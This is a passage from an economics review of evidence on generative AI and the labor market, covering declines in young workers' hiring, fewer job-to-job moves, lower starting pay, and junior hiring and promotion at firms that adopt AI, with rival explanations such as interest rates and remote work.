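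The estimated effect also depends on how education is treated. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points when the authors adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. They don't assume the smaller figure is better. Graduates may have struggled in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjustment is right. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

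The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial firms. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in the survey's weights may account for some of the difference, but it would still be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country.

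### The household survey

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in the CPS, the monthly household survey. Their November 2026 version uses data through June 2026. They had three language models rate each occupation's exposure to four generations of AI, from the systems that preceded ChatGPT to agents that carry out multi-step work. They then used the increase in each occupation's score from the first generation to the last to compare occupations whose workers were similar in age, education and other characteristics.

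From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. Total employment did not change significantly. For the years before ChatGPT, the same method gave a fall of less than 1%, well within the margin of error.

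The decline was about 10% among young workers without a college degree and about 3% among young graduates, though the estimate for graduates was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations rose by about 4%. Unemployment did not increase among young people who had last worked in these occupations, and Dominski and colleagues found signs that fewer young people were entering them from unemployment or from outside the labor force. As in the payroll records, the decline seems to have come from reduced hiring.

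Office and administrative jobs employ 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimated decline. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, whose exposure rose the most, contribute 2%. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with small increases in exposure, such as nursing, where employment of young workers held up. The estimate therefore partly reflects the growth of health care.

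The size of the estimated decline also depends heavily on the latest data. It was about 3% for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025 and about 8% one quarter later. The survey has few young workers in any one occupation, so another year of data could change the estimate a lot.

### Which young workers are affected

Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes either study's result, so neither suggests that this is mainly a problem for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge taught in formal education, which would make new graduates especially vulnerable, but Dominski and colleagues find the clearest decline among people who never finished college.

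The two studies disagree partly because they treat education differently. The CPS records each person's education, whereas the payroll study uses the share of graduates in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among young workers had fallen overall in occupations where more than 70% of workers had degrees, but that AI exposure made little difference there. Exposure mattered more in occupations where fewer than 30% had degrees, with employment falling in the most exposed jobs and growing in the least exposed. Dominski and colleagues compare occupations with a similar mix of education, so a fall common to all graduate work largely cancels out in their results.

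The samples differ too. ADP's firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The payroll study follows 22–25-year-olds, while "under 30" includes people too young to have a degree. The CPS estimate for young graduates is so imprecise that it is compatible with a 9% decline. The evidence of fewer openings in clerical and customer service work is therefore fairly strong, but the effect of AI on graduates remains uncertain. Young women saw steeper declines than young men in the payroll data because more of them do highly exposed work.

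### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the fall in hiring, the fall should not have started before employers had much AI to use. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers from each broad occupation were to be claiming benefits. This risk began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then leveled off. An earlier tool, GitHub's Copilot, had been completing programmers' code since June 2022, but it could hardly have affected legal and office workers.

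Benefit claims contain little information about people who never got a first job, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. In the first few months after graduation, each class from 2013 to 2020 took a larger share of the most exposed jobs than of jobs in general. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure, and their shortfall also began before ChatGPT was released. They were underrepresented in well-paid jobs too, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates generally, not just in exposed work.

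Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier but argue that the later fall is too large to be a continuation of that divergence. In their data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

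Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have conceded part of the argument about timing. Their 2026 paper, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 after adjusting for shocks to each firm, and attributed the earlier declines at least partly to other causes. The revised timeline is more plausible than the original, because few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months of its release. The evidence from early 2022 is a good reason not to blame ChatGPT for that year's slump, but it doesn't explain why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026.

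### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates explain the fall in entry-level jobs better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in four decades in March 2022. They found that job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April of that year, then fell sharply. About 38% of workers in these occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.

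They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. In an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, suppose firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, from 400 to 300, even though firms treated every age group alike. Older age bands lose workers at the top but gain as many from below.

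Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both arguments. Using another team's estimates of how each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, they found that exposed occupations were on average less sensitive, largely because construction is very sensitive and has low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the relative decline at 18 percentage points. This test is weaker than it looks, because the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. It is more convincing that the gap kept growing after interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

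Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations below the rate needed to replace those who aged out of the youngest age band. They found a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Beginners in exposed graduate jobs tend to start at a later age than beginners elsewhere, so the youngest band depends more on new hires, but the difference in starting age is much smaller in those two groups.

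The unemployment records give the interest rate explanation more support. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, the apparent effect of ChatGPT's release almost vanished once the model allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate. But rates rose steeply only once in the period, so anything else that hurt office workers from 2022 onward could produce the same result.

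Evidence from job advertisements is also mixed. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing beginners in particular. Lambert and Schindler instead looked at the years of experience employers asked for, and found that the share of advertisements open to people with three years or less had fallen in exposed occupations relative to others.

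### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler attribute most of this shift to remote work. Suppose a junior produces work worth $25 an hour but needs ten minutes of help each hour from a senior colleague whose time is worth $60 an hour. The help costs $10, so the junior adds $15. If explaining things over video takes 15 minutes instead of ten, she adds only $10. She may also learn more slowly from home, which makes training her less worthwhile. Employers then have a reason to hire somebody who already knows the job, with or without AI.

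The occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can do, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to separate the effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring. When they considered each factor alone, an increase of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same regression, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often undetectable. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors in the next three years.

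Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll data and got the opposite result. When the regression included both AI exposure and remote work, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure predicted a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025, while remote work predicted a small rise. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority levels that Revelio infers from résumés. The two teams also studied different workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline even among exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

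The CPS result falls in between. Dominski and colleagues found that it barely changed when they adjusted for the growth of remote work in each occupation since 2023. When they also adjusted for the initial level of remote work, the estimated decline shrank from about 8% to about 5%. Remote work therefore seems to explain part of the decline, but not all of it.

The two causes may also be connected. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic led firms to split junior jobs into separate tasks and put the routine ones into a form that machines can read. A firm that learned to send Ruth's invoices to her home would then find it easier to send them to a chatbot. If so, a regression that assigns the decline to one cause or the other will understate how much they work together.

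### Over-hiring after the pandemic

Technology companies hired quickly in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022. In principle, a tax change that year made matters worse, because American firms had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of claiming it at once. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, nobody has yet published a peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on employment.

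This correction could account for much of the trouble young programmers had in 2022 and 2023, but it explains less of the wider pattern. Excluding technology firms changes the payroll result only slightly, and customer service contributes most to the decline in the CPS. A correction should also end once employment returns to normal, but the relative position of young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to its pre-pandemic level by late 2022.

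A general boom and later decline in educated office work does not fully explain the decline among under-30s. When Dominski and colleagues compared only occupations within the same major group, such as one kind of office job with another, the decline among under-30s was still about 10% per standard deviation.

Studies of firms that adopt AI offer another way to separate these causes, but their results conflict. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a relative fall in junior employment at American firms that adopted AI, but other research cited in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found no reduction in hiring where adoption is highest.

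### Evidence from Europe

Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the main parts of the American payroll study with data on Finland's whole population. They found no systematic displacement of young workers in exposed occupations. Youth employment fell modestly, which they attributed to demographic change. According to their institute ETLA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, the data came from the national income register, and AI exposure did not hold back wage growth either.

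Humlum and Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion in Denmark. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that early-career employment declined there too, but the comparison of workplaces did not suggest that AI was the cause. Employers that adopted chatbots created and cut about as many jobs as they would have otherwise.

Sweden looks more like the United States. Lodefalk and colleagues found a significant drop in young people's employment in occupations that use AI heavily, such as software development and customer service. Lodefalk says in a research news release, AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, that generative AI appears to be partly responsible. The release attributes the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to the weak economy.

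An article in ProMarket gives a similar explanation for the job advertisements. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could separate the two effects. They found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced the number of advertisements.

Finnish and Swedish employers could buy the same AI systems, so the technology's capabilities alone can't explain why young workers fared differently in the two countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that labor market structure and policy protected young workers in Finland. Alternatively, something other than AI may have hurt young Swedes. The two Swedish findings are compatible because an employer can advertise as many jobs as before but give more of them to experienced workers.

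## Moving from one employer to another

Once somebody has a first job, offers from other employers become an important source of higher pay. In a 1998 model by Burdett and Mortensen, firms pay different wages for the same work, and workers keep receiving offers while employed. They accept those that pay more, so over the years they climb a *job ladder* from low-paying firms to high-paying ones. Firms near the bottom keep losing staff to the firms above them, which gives them a reason to pay everyone more, including employees who never look for another job.

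In a 2002 model by Postel-Vinay and Robin, firms bid against each other for a particular worker. Suppose Ruth earns $30 an hour at the building supplier, where her work is worth $36 an hour. A garden center where her work would be worth $34 tries to hire her. The supplier can match its best offer, so she stays and her pay rises to $34. Then the trucking company, where her work would be worth $40, makes an offer. The supplier won't go above $36, so Ruth leaves for slightly more than that. The full model also accounts for her hopes of later raises, which can change the exact figures. The offers raised her pay because they were credible. If the supplier knew that nobody else was hiring clerks, it would have no reason to match an offer.

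Labor statistics record job changes but not the offers people turn down. If people change jobs less often because employers are making fewer offers, pay can be lower even for those who would never have left.

### Fewer moves in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on AI and job-to-job moves comes from Azar and colleagues. They studied American office industries, such as finance, information and professional services, using Revelio's résumé data from 2018 to June 2026. They divided workers into about 1.7 million groups, each covering one occupation at one firm in one metropolitan area. For example, a bank's accounts clerks in Chicago would be one group, and its security guards in Chicago would be another.

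They then compared groups at the same firm in the same year, which cancels out anything that affects all the bank's staff equally. They also removed changes common to each metropolitan area and adjusted for how well each occupation suits remote work. The estimate shows whether moves fell further after 2022 among the clerks, whose work is more exposed to AI, than among the guards.

An increase of 1 in exposure, the whole length of the scale, goes with a fall of 6.9 percentage points in the share of workers who move to another job in a year. The 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure are about 0.4 apart, so the fall is 2.8 points larger at the 90th. The table shows this alongside the results for other separations. Dividing each change by its size relative to the mean rate before ChatGPT gives that mean rate.

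| Yearly rate | Change, 10th to 90th percentile | Relative to earlier mean | Implied earlier mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separations | −3.0 points | −18.6% | 16.1% |
| Job-to-job transitions | −2.8 points | −28.8% | 9.7% |
| Moves to persistent non-employment | −0.2 points (not significant) | −3.9% | About 5% |

(The two kinds of separation add up to slightly less than the total, as they also do in the study's own averages.)

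Before ChatGPT, about 97 in every 1,000 workers moved to a new employer each year. With 28 fewer moves, the figure would be 69, so someone who used to move every ten years on average would now move every 14 or 15. This estimate compares occupations with each other, so any decline common to all of them would be in addition to it.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in moves is 1.8 to 3.7 points. For persistent non-employment, it runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.3, so the results are consistent with a small increase in job loss but not a large one. Separations fell in all nine combinations of rank and age, including senior staff over 40.

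### Lower starting pay, mostly for juniors

Azar and colleagues also found that pay fell in exposed occupations relative to others. The table gives the differences in starting pay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure.

| Rank of new position | Average since ChatGPT | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not significant) | −1.8% (not significant) |
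| All ranks | −5.8% | −10.8% |

Starting pay fell more for all ranks together than at any one rank. This may be because new positions shifted toward lower ranks, which would reduce average starting pay even if no individual post paid less, but the samples also differ. Junior pay fell in every age group, with the largest estimate for juniors over 40, so the problem is not confined to people at the start of their careers. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones and found that starting pay fell by almost the same amount in junior and mid-level positions, 6.3% and 5.9%. The gap between ranks was clearer when the researchers compared occupations within firms.

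Revelio estimates most of these starting wages, but the pay employers listed in job advertisements also fell, by 8.7% in 2026. Official wage statistics, which cover everyone in a job, not only new starters, show a relative fall of 4.9% in 2025. That result is less secure because it depends on the study's preferred statistical weights, which make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable. The average fall since ChatGPT's release is 4.6% with the weights and only about 1.3% without them.

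A relative fall in wages does not necessarily mean that anyone took a pay cut. According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that wages rose between 2019 and 2024 in occupations at every level of exposure. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. Azar and colleagues found no significant change in employment in the official statistics. They estimate a relative fall of about 11%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than 25% to a rise of 10%, so a large fall can't be ruled out.

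Workers who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8–9% higher than similar colleagues. But starting pay has fallen in groups where these skills have spread, so the skills may help people compete for jobs that pay less than they used to.

Senior staff also moved between employers less often, yet their pay hardly changed. This suggests that fewer moves are not the only reason for juniors' lower pay. Employers may also need less of the work that juniors do.

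### When staff respond less to pay

An employer that cuts pay saves money on the workers who stay but loses others. How many it loses depends on the *separation elasticity*, the percentage change in the separation rate when pay is 1% higher. Azar and colleagues estimated an average of −2.27. If a firm has 1,000 employees and 161 leave each year, paying 1% more would reduce departures by 2.27%, or about four people a year.

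Firms often raise pay when they are already losing staff, so directly comparing pay with departures would be misleading. The researchers therefore split occupations at random into two sets. They used one set to measure how well each firm pays in general, then used that measure to predict its pay in the other. For example, a bank's pay for programmers helps predict its pay for clerks, but is unlikely to be a response to clerks resigning.

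A standard formula links this elasticity to the gap between what workers produce and what they earn. Suppose a firm's hires balance its departures, so that its staff *N* equals yearly recruits divided by the separation rate. Paying 1% more reduces the separation rate by |η|%, where η is the separation elasticity. If it also attracts |η|% more recruits, the firm's staff grows by about 2|η|%. The elasticity of the firm's labor supply is therefore

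ε = 2|η|

Let *p* be the value of what one more worker produces and *w* her pay. A firm that maximizes its profit, (*p* − *w*)*N*, gains *p* − *w* from each extra worker but has to raise everyone's pay to attract her. It stops where

(*p* − *w*)/*w* = 1/ε = 1/(2|η|)

With the average elasticity, ε is 4.54 and the gap is 1/4.54, or 22% of pay. If Ruth earns $30 an hour, her work is worth about $36.60. Suppose rival firms stop recruiting and the elasticity shrinks to −1.5. Then ε falls to 3 and the gap grows to 33%. Her work is still worth $36.60, but her employer pays her $27.45 because fewer people will leave over the lower wage.

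The next table shows the study's estimates at the average exposure of each fifth of workers. The last column applies the formula to a worker whose output has not changed.

| Fifth, by AI exposure | Elasticity before ChatGPT | Elasticity after | Gap before | Gap after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.87 | −1.36 | 27% | 37% | −7.4% |
| Second | −2.00 | −1.32 | 25% | 38% | −9.4% |
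| Third | −2.29 | −1.44 | 22% | 35% | −9.6% |
| Fourth | −2.65 | −1.62 | 19% | 31% | −9.2% |
| Highest | −5.16 | −2.95 | 10% | 17% | −6.2% |

Azar and colleagues conclude that employers' power over pay has grown most in exposed occupations. Proportionally, the gap did grow most in the most exposed fifth of occupations, by 75%. But it started small there, and the implied loss of pay is lower in that fifth than in any other. The formula therefore can't explain why pay fell more in exposed occupations. Workers in the most exposed fifth also still respond to pay about twice as strongly as those in the least exposed fifth.

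The elasticities are stronger evidence of narrower options for workers than the formula is of lost pay. Azar and colleagues call the gaps illustrative, since bargaining, perks and ideas of fairness also affect pay. The formula also assumes that hiring balances departures, which is doubtful in a period when firms were changing how many people they recruited. Employers may have gained this power without trying to, because the elasticity would also shrink if they needed less of the exposed work or became choosier about applicants, or if workers struggled to move into less exposed jobs.

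### The household survey

Ahn and Carollo found a similar slowdown across all industries in the CPS. They divided the labor force into four groups by whether exposure and adoption were above or below their 2025 averages. The monthly rates in the table are averages for January 2012 to May 2026, and the last column covers the end of 2022 to May 2026.

| Exposure and adoption | Share of labor force | Unemployed who find a job each month | Workers who change employer each month | Workers who become unemployed each month | Change in unemployment rate |
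|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high (software developers, lawyers) | 24% | 22.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | Just under +1 point |
| High exposure, low adoption (hospital nurses) | 27% | 26.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% | About +0.5 points |
| Low exposure, high adoption (car assemblers) | 6% | 25.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | Slightly down |
| Both low (cooks, carpenters) | 43% | 28.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% | +0.4 points |

A monthly rate of 1.9% adds up to about 23 moves a year per 100 workers, more than twice the rate in the résumé data. People often leave short jobs off their profiles, and the résumé study excludes groups with very high turnover, so comparing trends across the two sources is safer than comparing levels.

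Job switching fell in all four groups, and both job switching and job finding fell most among workers high on both measures. After adjusting for age, education and demand for each occupation, Ahn and Carollo found that since 2023 an unemployed person from this group had been 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a given month than one from the group low on both. Much of that gap is long-standing, since the long-run averages differ by 5.6 points. Unemployment rose most, by 1.4 points, in occupations where AI could do or speed up at least three-quarters of the work, but only 4% of the labor force works in them.

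The survey also asks people who have stayed with their employer whether their usual activities have changed since the previous month. About 1.1% say yes in an average month. The rate was similar at all levels of exposure through 2024, but from about 2025 it rose noticeably faster in the most exposed occupations. AI-driven reorganization could explain this, but so could a hiring freeze, because the remaining staff have to take over the duties of colleagues who leave.

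Changing employer still seems to raise pay for those who manage it. Since large language models arrived, each standard deviation of AI exposure has raised yearly pay growth by about 4.5 percentage points more for people who changed employer than for people who stayed. The evidence that this advantage has grown is statistically weak, and working in an industry with high AI adoption now reduces the pay gain from moving. When offers are scarce, people may also accept only the best ones, so the average raise can grow even as fewer people get one.

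### A small rise in the natural rate of unemployment

If people can't get from occupations with poor prospects into those with better ones, unemployment stays higher even in normal times. Economists call this *reallocation pressure*. It can increase without any extra layoffs. When a share *s* of workers becomes unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed finds work, the unemployment rate settles at

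*u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*)

For the group high on both exposure and adoption, the long-run average rates of job loss (0.7%) and job finding (22.9%) imply an unemployment rate of 0.7/(0.7 + 22.9), or 3.0%. If the job-finding rate fell to 18% and job loss stayed the same, unemployment would settle at 3.7%.

Ahn and Carollo estimated the long-run trend in both rates for each of their four groups, excluding the worst of the pandemic and business-cycle swings. With these trends, the formula gives the 0.2-point rise in the natural rate mentioned earlier, between the end of 2022 and mid-2026. That is about 340,000 people in a labor force of roughly 170 million. The group high on both measures accounts for 0.12 points of the rise, and other highly exposed workers account for about 0.05. The group low on both accounts for another 0.05, which Ahn and Carollo suspect has other causes, such as immigration.

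A second method uses the spread in unemployed people's chances of finding work. Ahn and Carollo predicted each person's monthly chance and calculated how much AI had widened the standard deviation of these predictions since late 2022. Their answer was 0.8 percentage points. The implied rise in unemployment is

Δ*u* ≈ *U*/(α*f*√(2π)) × 0.8

where *U* is the starting unemployment rate (0.04), *f* is the job-finding rate (0.3) and α measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. The result is 0.14 points if α is 0.3 and 0.09 if it is 0.5.

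The two methods roughly agree, but the second is less independent than it looks because it assumes that a given level of AI adoption always has the same effect on a person's chances. Adoption rose sharply and unevenly across industries in 2024 and 2025, so under that assumption the predicted chances were bound to spread out. The first method has wide margins of error in every group, and Ahn and Carollo describe their result as a risk that the natural rate has risen.

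### AI or a general slowdown

Americans in general have been changing jobs less. Irwin reports that the job openings rate, or vacancies as a share of all filled and unfilled jobs, peaked at 7.5% in March 2022 and fell to 4% by December 2025. Recruiters told Marketplace, in *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (2026), that so little movement is very unusual. AI is very unlikely to have started this slowdown, since the peak came eight months before ChatGPT's release, but it may explain why job moves fell further in occupations more exposed to AI.

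Ahn and Carollo note that unemployment among less exposed workers, such as cooks and laborers, usually responds more to the business cycle, so an ordinary downturn would have hit them harder. This time, the most exposed workers fared worse. Among highly exposed workers, job finding also fell further in industries that had adopted more AI.

However, as the evidence on first jobs showed, this slowdown hit offices unusually hard, and the industries that adopt the most AI include technology firms that had over-hired. Azar and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully account for this. They compare workers at the same firm, which holds constant the employer that people might leave, but the offers come from other employers. If banks everywhere recruited fewer clerks because of high interest rates, clerks would move less than guards even if nobody used AI. The researchers did run stricter tests that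 removed every national or local change affecting an occupation, and the fall in pay became larger, but they report these tests only for pay and not for moves between employers.

The timing also makes AI a more convincing explanation for the changes since 2025 than for the first drop in moves. The relative fall in moves was already 1.9 points in 2023, when few firms had reorganized their work around AI, and grew only to 2.7 points in 2024 and 3.1 in 2026. Relative to other occupations, moves in exposed occupations were also 0.7 points higher in 2019 than in 2022, so some of the decline may have begun earlier. By contrast, the relative fall in starting pay more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, and changes of activity within jobs picked up only in 2025.

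Ahn and Carollo report signs of recovery in the first half of 2026 for workers with both high exposure to AI and high adoption of it. Job finding, job switching and the number of vacancies per unemployed person all improved. They suggest that employers have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. AI use was still spreading during this recovery, so if AI was holding back recruitment, part of its effect may have been temporary.

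Azar and colleagues' data show no such recovery, but people who moved in early 2026 may not have updated their profiles yet. National figures are mixed too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports that openings in October were the highest since May 2024, while hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million. Sellers' *Small employers are hiring fastest* (2026) reports that employers are posting more jobs than they fill, with some of the biggest gaps in finance.

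### Other reasons to stay put

*How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), a research summary from IESE Business School, where two of the three researchers work, interprets the fall in moves as a sign that employees have fewer options elsewhere. But people also stay in jobs they like. If AI took over the dullest part of someone's work, they might turn down an offer they would once have accepted. Employers could then fill that job at lower pay because it had become more pleasant. Contentment could also explain why the unemployed take longer to find work, since fewer jobs open up when people stay.

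Data on moves and pay alone can't rule out that workers are staying because they are content. A survey of the offers people receive and reject would help, because contented workers would reject more offers, whereas a weak market would mean fewer offers. The headline of Sellers' article says that employees aren't happy but are staying, which hints that contentment isn't the reason.

Some workers may be afraid to change employers. New recruits are often the first to go when a firm cuts staff, so a worker who expects AI to threaten her occupation has a reason to stay where she has seniority, and may refuse a better offer. If her employer guesses that she will refuse it, she can't use the offer to get a raise either.

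The age of the workforce could also matter. Young people change jobs often, and firms that hire fewer beginners end up with older staff who move less. This can't be the whole explanation, because separations fell within every age group. However, the youngest group spans ages 22 to 30, and its average age may have risen.

People may be finding new opportunities without leaving their employer. A clerk who takes charge of her firm's new software may gain as much as she would have by changing employers. Changes in work activities have become more common in the occupations most exposed to AI, but there is little sign that they have brought higher pay. Before large language models, each standard deviation of exposure added about 0.65 percentage points to the yearly pay growth of workers who stayed with their employer. Ahn and Carollo's estimates imply that it now adds about 0.15.

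## Hiring, leaving and promotion inside firms that adopt AI

When people change employers less often, their careers depend more on the firm they already work for. Exposure scores rate occupations rather than employers, so several studies compare what happens to junior staff at firms that adopt AI and at firms that don't.

### How the flows add up

A firm's junior workforce next year depends on this year's and on three flows:

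juniors next year = juniors this year + hires − separations − promotions out of the junior ranks

Suppose a firm has 100 juniors. The invented figures below show one year with AI and one without.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI on junior headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors at the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hires | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Separations | 18 | 16 | +2 |
| Promotions | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
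| **Juniors at the end** | **104** | **99.5** | **−4.5** |

(Half a promotion makes sense as an average over many such firms.)

With AI, the firm ends the year with 4.5 fewer juniors, even though fewer juniors left. A fall in junior employment is therefore not evidence that a firm dismissed people. Part of the fall can even be good news, because promotions, like resignations, reduce the number of juniors.

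In this example, AI raises the promotion rate from 8% to 8.5%, but a higher rate can still produce fewer promotions if there are fewer juniors. The next table assumes that the firm hires 30 juniors a year without AI and 24 with it, and that the rates of leaving and promotion don't change over time.

| Year | Juniors at the start, without AI | Promotions at 8% | Juniors at the start, with AI | Promotions at 8.5% |
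|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 104 | 8.3 | 99.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 107 | 8.6 | 99.1 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 110.8 | 8.9 | 98.6 | 8.4 |
| Long run | 115.4 | 9.2 | 98.0 | 8.3 |

From the third year on, the firm with AI promotes fewer people, although each of its juniors is more likely to be promoted. A study that reported only the promotion rate would show an improvement throughout.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

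The largest study of these flows is by Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to introduce the technology. Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters from 2015 onward, with no break in the trend after ChatGPT's release.

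The study also estimates how each flow of juniors changed at adopters, relative to other firms, from the start of 2023.

| Juniors, per firm and quarter | Change at adopters | Standard error | Mean before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | −4.0 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Separations | −1.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Promotion rate | +0.033 percentage points | 0.014 | 0.82% |

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in junior hires at firms that adopted AI as about 80% of the earlier mean. That makes the fall sound larger than it was, because the mean of 5.1 appears to cover all firms, most of them small firms that never adopted AI. The average adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer junior hires is a drop of about 25%.

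The staffing equation shows how much each flow matters. The average adopter has 546 employees, about 41% of them junior, which makes roughly 226 juniors. A rise of 0.033 percentage points in their promotion rate is 0.07 extra promotions a quarter. The change in junior headcount each quarter is then

−4.0 + 1.1 − 0.07 ≈ −3.0

Over six quarters that adds up to 18 juniors, or 8% of the group, close to the study's direct estimate of 9%. Slower hiring more than accounts for the decline, and promotion contributes almost nothing.

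The change in promotion is equally small for juniors, at one extra promotion a quarter for every 3,000 of them. Their promotion rate rose to about 4% above its earlier level, but if the junior group is 9% smaller, the number of promotions still falls by about 5% (1.04 × 0.91 = 0.95).

In the August 2025 version of their study, Hosseini and Lichtinger reported that promotions increased at firms that adopted AI. In the May 2026 version, they described the increase as small and gave promotion only a minor role. The estimate has not been statistically significant in every revision, so it is poor evidence that AI speeds up promotion.

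### Automation or anticipation

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, firms give simple tasks to juniors and complex ones to seniors. AI takes over the simplest tasks, so the firm needs fewer juniors. AI also helps workers with the tasks they keep, and it helps juniors more than seniors. A junior who works faster may do what two people used to do, which reduces hiring further if the firm's output doesn't grow. But she may also become good enough to take over some senior work, which would make juniors more valuable.

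To test these ideas, the researchers used a language model to list the tasks mentioned in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. Tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI. For each standard deviation of exposure to AI, growth in how often a task appeared was about four percentage points lower than at other firms, though this result is only marginally significant. Senior advertisements showed no such decline. The researchers also found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs.

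The decline in junior employment at adopters was also concentrated in exposed occupations. Between late 2022 and early 2025, adopters' employment in highly exposed junior jobs fell by about 7% relative to their least exposed junior jobs, after accounting for the same comparison at other firms. But adopters had expanded these highly exposed jobs unusually quickly since 2018, and the fall reversed only about half of that expansion. A correction after too much hiring could produce a similar pattern, although that explanation would have to account for why senior staff in exposed occupations were unaffected.

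In the main comparison, which ignores the date of each firm's first advertisement, junior employment at adopters started to fall in early 2023. Most adopters had not yet advertised by then, so the timing does not easily fit a simple explanation based on automation. The event study, which lines firms up by the date of their first advertisement, gives more plausible timing. In that analysis, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and is 8% lower after eight quarters.

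Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected to automate those jobs later. Suppose a new clerk costs $50,000 a year and does work worth $53,000. If the firm expects software to replace her next year, and dismissing her would cost $5,000, the firm is better off not hiring her, even though no software can do her job yet. This would explain why hiring fell while separations did not rise, but they can't test the explanation directly with their data. If it is right and firms have overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

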